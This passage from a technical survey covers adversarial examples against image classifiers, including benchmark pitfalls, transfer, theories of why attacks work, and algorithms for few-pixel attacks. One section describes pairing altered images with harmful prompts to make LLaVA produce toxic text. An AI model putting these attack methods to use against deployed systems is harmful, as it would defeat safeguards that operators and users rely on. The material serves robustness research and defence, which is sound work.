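In all three cases, the modified network appeared more robust than the original under AutoAttack, but a better attack then brought its measured robustness below the original's. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and RobustBench lists an attack that uses BPDA to get around this step. For the third network, adversarial examples made on the original network were enough. Carlini and Wagner had recommended this transfer test in 2016.

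A newer result raises the same doubt. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds random noise to the image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges. The CIFAR-10 network, which was also adversarially trained, kept 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, slightly more than the leader's 73.71%, but 73.00% under the version that averages over the randomness. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, but they also designed an attack to get around it, and smaller networks with the same defence still gained accuracy under that attack. RobustBench's current rules exclude the defence because it uses random noise.

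RobustBench has leaderboards for L-infinity, L2 and common corruptions such as fog and blur, with L2 results only for CIFAR-10. It has none for L1 or for changes to a few pixels. A developer can therefore reach the top of RobustBench without testing a network on the sparse changes that the L-infinity budget rules out.

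## What the attacks showed about image classifiers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see can make an accurate classifier mislabel an image. Researchers had generally assumed that such a classifier would cope with tiny variations of its training images, because changes that small almost never alter what a picture shows. Later experiments showed that other networks also misclassify many of these altered images, and that some of the images still cause errors after being printed and photographed. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none accounts for all the evidence.

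### Accurate networks that fail on every image

One of the 2013 MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, classified all its training images correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Yet the L-BFGS attack fooled it on every training image with an average change of 0.058. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors on the training images, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them.

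Networks without hidden layers had the same weakness. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. As the decay increased, the average change needed to fool the classifiers rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but their test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

They also attacked AlexNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

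"Intriguing properties of neural networks" examined how such small changes could matter by calculating the most that each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that adversarial examples exist, but they are high enough to allow a tiny change to grow large.

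### Images that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then gave the images altered for one MNIST model to the others. The figures are error rates on the training images:

| Images altered for | Linear, light decay | Linear, heavy decay | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light decay | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
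| Linear, heavy decay | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| 100-100 network | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-200 network | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| None (random noise) | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| None (unaltered) | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |

The autoencoder model is a classifier built on features from a network that had learned to reconstruct its input.

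Some of these figures are weak evidence that altered images transfer between models. The linear model with heavy decay misclassified 21.1% of the images altered for the 100-100 network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The results for the two deeper networks are clearer evidence, because neither network made any errors on unaltered or noisy images. The 100-100 network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered for the 200-200 network.

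The networks in this test had all trained on the same images, so they might have shared quirks of that training set. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks of the same design on each. They altered test images to fool the first network and then tested the second network on them. It misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the first network's decision boundary, which would explain why a somewhat larger change in the same direction transfers much better.

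### Printed photographs

In these experiments, the altered image went into the network as a file. Kurakin and colleagues instead printed original and altered ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photos automatically. They did not carefully control the angle or distance, and they took no steps to preserve the perturbations.

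Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With a budget of 16 out of 255, the network's accuracy was:

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on image files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Photography undid 72.2% of its successful attacks, compared with 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 12.5% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography easily disturb. Attacks with smaller budgets also survived less often. With FGSM at 2 out of 255, photography undid 61.1% of the successful attacks.

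Because an attacker could also choose which images to print, the researchers ran a second test using only images on which the attack had worked and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. For FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%. For the two iterative attacks, accuracy was 60.0% and 87.5%, higher than with random images. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore did not indicate that an iterative attack would still work after the image was printed and photographed.

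Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tested some of the prints on a phone app that used a different classifier. The app recognised a photograph of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered versions.

### Rare pockets in the space of images

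As a tentative explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets in the space of possible images. These pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never contains an image from one, but so widely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational.

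Tiny pockets would explain why a network can be accurate on test images, withstand random noise and still fail on inputs close to every image. They don't explain transfer, because there is no obvious reason why two separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places. Adversarial images that still fool a network after being printed and photographed are also evidence against this explanation, because printing and photographing an image changes every pixel in ways the attacker did not plan, which should move the image out of a tiny pocket.

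Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea more directly by moving an MNIST image steadily along the FGSM direction and recording the network's logits. The logits changed along nearly straight lines. Once the network had switched to a wrong class, it stayed wrong over a wide range, so the adversarial examples along that line formed a continuous region.

### Small changes that add up

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced FGSM, gave a linear explanation in which many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. This explains why linear classifiers also fail and why an attack with a single gradient step works. It also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, changing an image in a direction that fools one will usually fool another.

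Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by attacking a deep maxout network and showing the resulting images to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network responds strongly only to images close to stored patterns, so it behaves much less linearly. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. With nine wrong classes, both figures are far above chance, so shared linear behaviour probably explains much of the agreement, but not all.

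Averaging several networks did little to prevent these errors, which suggests that the networks shared many of their weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. The combination misclassified 91.1% of the images made to fool all twelve and 87.9% of those made to fool only one.

Linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough to make a classifier fragile, though. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a counterexample that uses CIFAR-sized images that are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a linear classifier can withstand any L-infinity change up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. The network was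 still robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

The linear account also doesn't explain why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people can't see. Fawzi and colleagues described a simple case in 2015. Suppose one class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the first class and darker by $a$ in the second. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixels gets every image right, but an L2 change of $a\sqrt{d}$ is enough to fool it. For a 28 by 28 image with $a = 0.01$, this is 0.28, or a change of 0.01 to each pixel. A classifier that detected the direction of the line would be much harder to fool, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal which of the two clues it uses.

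### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real datasets contain many clues like the overall brightness in this example. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

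$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)} .$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without making a change that a person would notice.

Their main evidence is an experiment in which every label looks wrong:

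1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class, and use a small targeted perturbation to make the network output that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
5. Test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

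If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful about real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label, it scored 43.7%. The second result is more striking because training then consistently paired each picture's visible content with a wrong label. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

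This account explains transfer well, since networks trained on the same kind of data would pick up the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contained some visible content of the new class. Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Part of the 63.3% therefore probably comes from robust features. When trained on images relabelled by the fixed rule, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result does not have this problem.

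### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find perturbations with no useful pattern. The attack had to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the right answer. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network output the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

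Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment using the fixed rule. A new network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. One trained on the non-transferring images classified 2.5% correctly and usually gave the shifted label instead, as if the perturbations were not there. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They added that networks trained on perturbations that don't transfer also don't learn to classify test images correctly, which supports their explanation of transfer.

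Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common the two kinds are. They scored each adversarial image by how much the attack changed the average output of four other networks with the same design. A score near 1 means the change was as large as the usual difference between real images of the two classes, which suggests the attack altered useful features. A score near 0 suggests a flaw in the attacked network alone, which they call a bug.

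On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful PGD attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% at 32/255. Bugs therefore seem to account for many of the smallest successful perturbations, and useful features for most of the larger ones. However, the measure may overstate the share of bugs at small budgets, because a tiny perturbation that altered a useful feature only slightly would also affect the other networks less.

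Two other results suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the images designed not to transfer went back to their original label. They also trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At 1/255, this raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average L-infinity change needed to alter useful features stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

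If non-robust features cause most of the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by constructing images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, ordinary training on such images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it gave only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) interpreted a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on their network at 8/255 altered useful features, and concluded that the network had learned non-robust features again from the filtered images.

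The non-robust features may be less strange than they first seemed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter such a detail without changing the rest of the animal.

Another proposal is that adversarial examples can result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so that a change to one feature also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can shift a feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks transfer between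 networks because correlations in the training data determine which features overlap, so separately trained networks end up with similar weaknesses. It concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

### Why random noise seldom finds an error

None of this requires errors to be rare in the way the pocket theory describes. Random changes to thousands of coordinates mostly cancel out. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to change the classification.

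Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derived a limit on the chance of success. Suppose that the boundary is flat and a distance $a$ away, and that the noise is a random point in a ball of radius $r$ around the image. The probability of crossing the boundary is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a^2}{r^2}\right)^{d/2} .$$

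For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$ when the noise is up to five times as long as the best perturbation, and about $10^{-7}$ when it is ten times as long.

Sutton and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with a separate network for each pair of classes. A gradient attack could fool a typical network on about 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With noise up to twice the length of the successful attack, at least one perturbation caused an error on 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.57% at up to five times the length and 40.57% at up to ten times. On two ImageNet networks, noise up to ten times the length caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images.

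These results confirm that noise is a poor way to look for errors, but the flat-boundary formula underestimates how often it finds them. For noise at ten times the length, the formula predicts that 2,000 tries would find an error on at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they found one on two images in five. The boundary may be curved, or the gradient attack may have missed closer errors. If the nearest error were half as far away as the one the attack found, the upper limit on each try's chance of finding an error would rise from one in ten million to about one in a hundred.

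The geometry explains why a test with random noise can make a fragile network look safe, but not why the boundary is so close to every image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for the class "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as a cat with that confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in.

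In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region for a class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have regions with fewer dimensions, and this held across 18 networks. The regions in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of those networks' lowest-dimensional classes, images generated from noise began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

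This is a correlation, and the measurements are not fully independent. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network confident, the changed samples are still almost random, so they vary in nearly every direction. The region's high dimension may therefore result from its closeness to all inputs rather than cause it. The account also doesn't explain why networks share errors or why a network can learn about real images from perturbations, both of which the feature account explains.

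### Whether small norms measure the right thing

All of these experiments use a norm to define a small change, but norms match human vision poorly. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 20/255 hardly affects what a person sees, yet it is two and a half times the usual L-infinity budget and almost nine times the usual L2 budget. Conversely, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter found in user studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that changes within commonly used budgets could lead people to see a different digit or object (*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

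Norms may also describe attackers poorly. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Kurakin and colleagues mention a 2016 attack on face recognition in which the attacker wore printed glasses frames. The attacker could alter only the pixels on the frames but could alter them a lot, so a small L-infinity budget would exclude the attack.

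The usual defense of a norm budget is that it sets a minimum test. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for this from the way cameras store images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. A network that fails such a test has a fault, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. The argument is strongest for budgets near the precision of the image. It gives much less support to a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and it is no reason to treat a passing score as evidence of safety against large local changes, such as glasses frames.

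### Large vision-language models

Many current systems take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. They usually pass the image through an encoder, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and then pass the encoder's output to a language model. An attacker can use the same methods on these systems as on a classifier, with the loss measuring how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

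CLIP still has the problem, despite being trained on a huge and varied collection of pictures. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. The result was about the same for a string of random letters.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model with a CLIP encoder, using L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Without a defence, its performance at describing pictures and answering questions about them fell to near zero. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also describes large vision language models as inherently vulnerable, and tests defences for CLIP and LLaVA at a budget of only 2/255.

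Adversarial training also helps these models, but the results depend on the starting model. When Malik and colleagues applied it directly to an ordinary LLaVA model, performance got worse on both altered and unaltered images. They got better results by first replacing the encoder with one that had been adversarially trained on a large set of images and captions, then training the whole system around it. This raised question-answering accuracy under strong attacks by 11.7% over earlier defences that swap in a robust encoder without retraining the rest. It also added 28 points on CIDEr, a score that compares a caption with captions written by people. Adversarial training of the combined model added another 4.3% in accuracy and 1.9 CIDEr points.

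A successful attack can also do more than cause a wrong label. Malik and colleagues paired altered images with harmful text prompts to make the model produce toxic text. Their robust models produced it much less often, although they had not been trained against this kind of attack.

A defence that required much less computation also looked strong. Applying random transformations to each image before feeding it to the ordinary model raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in that test had the model's weights and did not know about the transformations. An attacker who did know could average the gradient over many random transformations, as in EOT.

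These results come from open models, because a white-box attack needs the weights. They show that greater scale and training on captions did not make LLaVA or CLIP robust, but they don't include robust accuracy for the largest closed models.

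## How attacks on a few pixels reuse these methods

Many attacks that limit the number of changed pixels reuse part of PGD, DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. They have to adapt it because gradient methods are most reliable over small steps, while attacks on only a few pixels work better when they change each pixel by a large amount.

### Choosing the pixels

The best few-pixel attack on a linear score is easy to find. Suppose the weights are again $(3, -2, 1, 0)$ and the greyscale pixel values are $(0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$. If the attacker sets each pixel to 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher score, the four pixels can raise the score by 0.9, 1.2, 0.5 and 0. An attacker who can change only one pixel turns the second one black and gains 1.2, although the first pixel has a larger weight. Changing two pixels can gain 2.1. Each pixel's contribution doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker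 can sort the pixels by contribution and change the top $k$. The verifier built by Deng and colleagues uses this shortcut. It bounds the network above and below by linear functions, whose worst case is the sum of the $k$ largest pixel contributions.

In the network itself, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the $k$ pixels that work best individually may not be the best set of $k$. An attacker can't try every set, because a CIFAR-10 image has about $5 \times 10^{41}$ sets of 20 pixels, even before choosing colours. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that finding the smallest number of changes that fools a model is NP-hard.

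### Why the gradient mispredicts a full pixel change

An attacker could still use the gradient to guess which pixels matter, but the gradient's linear prediction can be far off when a pixel changes across its full range.

The bound of $\lambda C/2$ on this error in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* comes from how far the gradient can drift during the change. Suppose the attacker changes pixel $i$ by $v$, which has one entry for each of its $C$ colour channels, and let $g_i$ be the part of the margin's gradient that belongs to this pixel. The linear prediction is that the margin changes by $g_i \cdot v$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel moves. After a fraction $t$ of the move, the gradient can have drifted by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|_2$. Adding up the effect of this drift over the whole move gives

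$$\big| \Delta m - g_i \cdot v \big| \le \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

where $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin. The last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1.

The possible error grows with the square of the change, while the predicted effect grows only in proportion to it. If a colour pixel moves by 8/255 in each channel, the error bound is about $0.0015\lambda_i$. If it goes from black to white, the bound is $1.5\lambda_i$, about 1,000 times as large, but the predicted effect grows only about 32 times. The predicted fall must be larger than $\lambda_i C/2$ for the gradient to guarantee that a new pixel will lower the margin.

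Nobody knows $\lambda_i$ for a real network, so the paper measured the errors directly. It paused a search just before its 1,000th step, on images that the search had not yet turned into adversarial examples, then tried changing each remaining pixel in turn and compared the true change in the margin with the change predicted from the gradient. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04. It was −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and −0.29 and −0.13 on two networks trained against sparse attacks. These figures may somewhat understate the gradient's accuracy, because the search had probably already succeeded on the images where the gradient worked well.

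The prediction errors were largest for the most promising pixels. On one of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.46 on average but lowered it by 0.07. On one robust ImageNet network, the margin was predicted to fall by 0.08 but rose by 0.05.

The gradient's signs were more useful than its size. For each new pixel, the signs determine one of eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. That colour was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

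### Growing and shrinking a set of pixels

An early answer to the choice of pixels was to add them greedily. Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Carlini and Wagner describe in detail, starts with no changes and adds pixels until the model outputs the target class $t$ or the attack reaches a limit. This is the few-pixel attack that defensive distillation seemed to stop. For every pair of coordinates $p$ and $q$, it computes two sums from the gradients of the logits:

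$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

The first sum, $\alpha$, is the effect on the target class, and the second, $\beta$, is the combined effect on all other classes. JSMA considers only pairs with a positive $\alpha$ and a negative $\beta$, and picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. A pair with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = -2$ scores 6, so it is chosen over one with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -1$, which scores 5. A pair with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$ is ineligible because its $\beta$ is positive.

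The search over pairs limits JSMA to small images. An ImageNet photograph at 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 coordinates, so each step would take about $2^{36}$ operations. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack succeeded far less often without this search.

Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel available and removes pixels one at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still available, to get an adversarial perturbation $\delta$.
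2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the attack's objective at the altered image.
3. Find the pixel for which $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ indicates the smallest contribution to the attack, return it to its original value and make it unavailable.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails. The last successful perturbation is the result.

The L2 attack can be reused for L0 because a simple rule outside it handles the pixel count, so each run only has to solve an ordinary smooth problem. Each run starts from the previous solution, which avoids most of the computation. Removing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, gave results with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

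The average number of changed pixels was much lower than for JSMA:

| Target class | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, JSMA | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Random | 16 | 56 | 13 | 58 |
| Hardest | 33 | 180 | 24 | 150 |

A version of JSMA that uses probabilities instead of logits did a little better on MNIST, with 45 pixels for random targets, but needed 110 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 48 pixels on average, about 0.05% of the image, when any wrong class counted as success. It needed 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

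Later measurements suggest one reason why shrinking works better. JSMA uses the gradient to estimate the effect of pixels it hasn't changed yet, while the Carlini–Wagner attack uses it to assess pixels that have already changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the gradient's ranking of pixels with their true ranking on five ImageNet models. The rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.65 for changed pixels and −0.17 to 0.12 for unchanged ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient ranked changed pixels more accurately than unchanged ones on some models and less accurately on others.

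### SparseFool and the walls of the box

DeepFool's L1 version makes sparse changes, because each step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. When Modas and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet network, it fooled the network on almost all images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. After clipping, the attack succeeded on only 13% of images, and clipping during the attack didn't help. Ignoring the valid range has little effect on DeepFool under L2, where each coordinate changes only slightly and few leave the range.

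The SparseFool attack takes the box into account from the start. It runs L2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary as flat there. Then it changes the coordinate with the largest weight until the image reaches this flat surface or the coordinate reaches the limit of the box. If the coordinate reaches its limit first, the attack moves on to the one with the next largest weight. Real boundaries curve, so the label may not have changed when the image reaches the surface. In that case, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new image.

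In the four-pixel example, suppose the score has to rise by 1. L1 DeepFool would raise the first pixel from 0.7 to 1.03, and clipping would leave the score 0.1 short. SparseFool raises that pixel to 1, which gains 0.9, and gets the remaining 0.1 by lowering the second pixel from 0.6 to 0.55. The result is valid and has the smallest possible L1 norm, 0.35. It is not the sparsest solution, because lowering the second pixel alone by 0.5 would be enough. SparseFool ranks coordinates by weight and ignores how far each can move within the valid range, which is right for minimizing L1 but not L0.

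SparseFool has one setting, $\lambda$, which makes it aim past the estimated boundary. With larger values, it fools the model more often and in fewer rounds, but changes more pixels. On MNIST, it changed 2.9 times fewer pixels than JSMA and ran 4.7 times faster. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.4 times fewer pixels and ran 15.5 times faster. It was also fast enough for ImageNet, where *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that it took an average of 7 seconds per image and changed 0.21% of the pixels. Random changes to the same number of pixel values fooled the networks far less often.

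### Projecting onto a pixel budget

PGD's projection turns out to be simple for a pixel budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, derived the exact projection for an attack called PGD0. It first clips every pixel to the box. Then it computes for each pixel how much closer the clipped value is to the proposed value than the original value was:

$$\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i - z_i\|_2^2 .$$

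Here $x_i$ is the original pixel, $y_i$ is the proposed pixel, and $z_i$ is $y_i$ after clipping. The projection keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ and resets the rest.

For example, suppose a step would move one grey pixel from 0.5 to 1.5 and another from 0 to 0.9. The first change is larger, but clipping cuts it to 0.5, so its score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The second needs no clipping and scores 0.81. With a budget of one pixel, the projection keeps the second.

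The projection is exact, but the search can still get stuck. After every step, any pixel outside the chosen $k$ goes back to its original value, so a new pixel has to displace, in a single step, one whose change may have built up over many. Under L2 or L-infinity, small gains at a coordinate can accumulate. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes PGD0 as very likely to get stuck like this, in a local maximum, because the permitted set is not convex.

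With 20 steps and 10 restarts, PGD0 reduced accuracy more than SparseFool did on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, with a limit of 100 changed pixels per image, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

The projection also works with separate limits for each pixel, which Croce and Hein used to make sparse changes harder to see. Their limits depend on how much the colours vary around a pixel, so the attack can't change a plain sky or a straight horizontal or vertical edge. In one ImageNet photograph, an attack without these limits changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes were obvious. With the limits, the attack had to change 2.7%, but the result looked like the original. The limited attacks fooled standard networks on about 50% to 70% of images.

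### Smoothing the count

An L0 count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coordinate changes, so its gradient is useless. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth function:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

σ-zero approximates the number of changed coordinates with a sum in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The attack divides this sum by the number of coordinates and adds it to a margin-based loss. As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, this loss is zero while the model misclassifies the input, so the optimiser then only reduces the count. If the model classifies the input correctly again, the loss returns. σ-zero therefore doesn't need to search for a weight $c$.

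Very small changes add almost nothing to the smooth count, so the optimiser leaves many of them in place, even though each one counts fully towards the true L0 count. σ-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the model misclassifies the image, and falls slightly when it doesn't. DDN and FMN adjust their budgets in much the same way.

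σ-zero counts coordinates, not pixels. This puts it at a disadvantage in tests with a pixel budget, because it has no reason to put its changes into the same pixels. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 20 pixels, it left 19% to 37% of all test images correctly classified, while the strongest attacks left about 3% to 12%. On two ImageNet networks with 50 pixels, it was about as strong as the best attack.

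### Learning a mask

Sparse-PGD separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of how to change them. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation of pixel $i$ as $\delta_i = M_i \, p_i$, where $p_i$ is a colour change and $M_i$ is 1 for the $k$ chosen pixels and 0 for the rest.

The colour changes are easy to update because their only limit is the valid range of pixel values. This range works like an L-infinity budget, so the attack uses PGD's sign steps. For the mask, the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores along the gradient of the loss, and selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Unlike in PGD0, a pixel outside the mask keeps its score from step to step, so the score can build up gradually until the pixel is selected.

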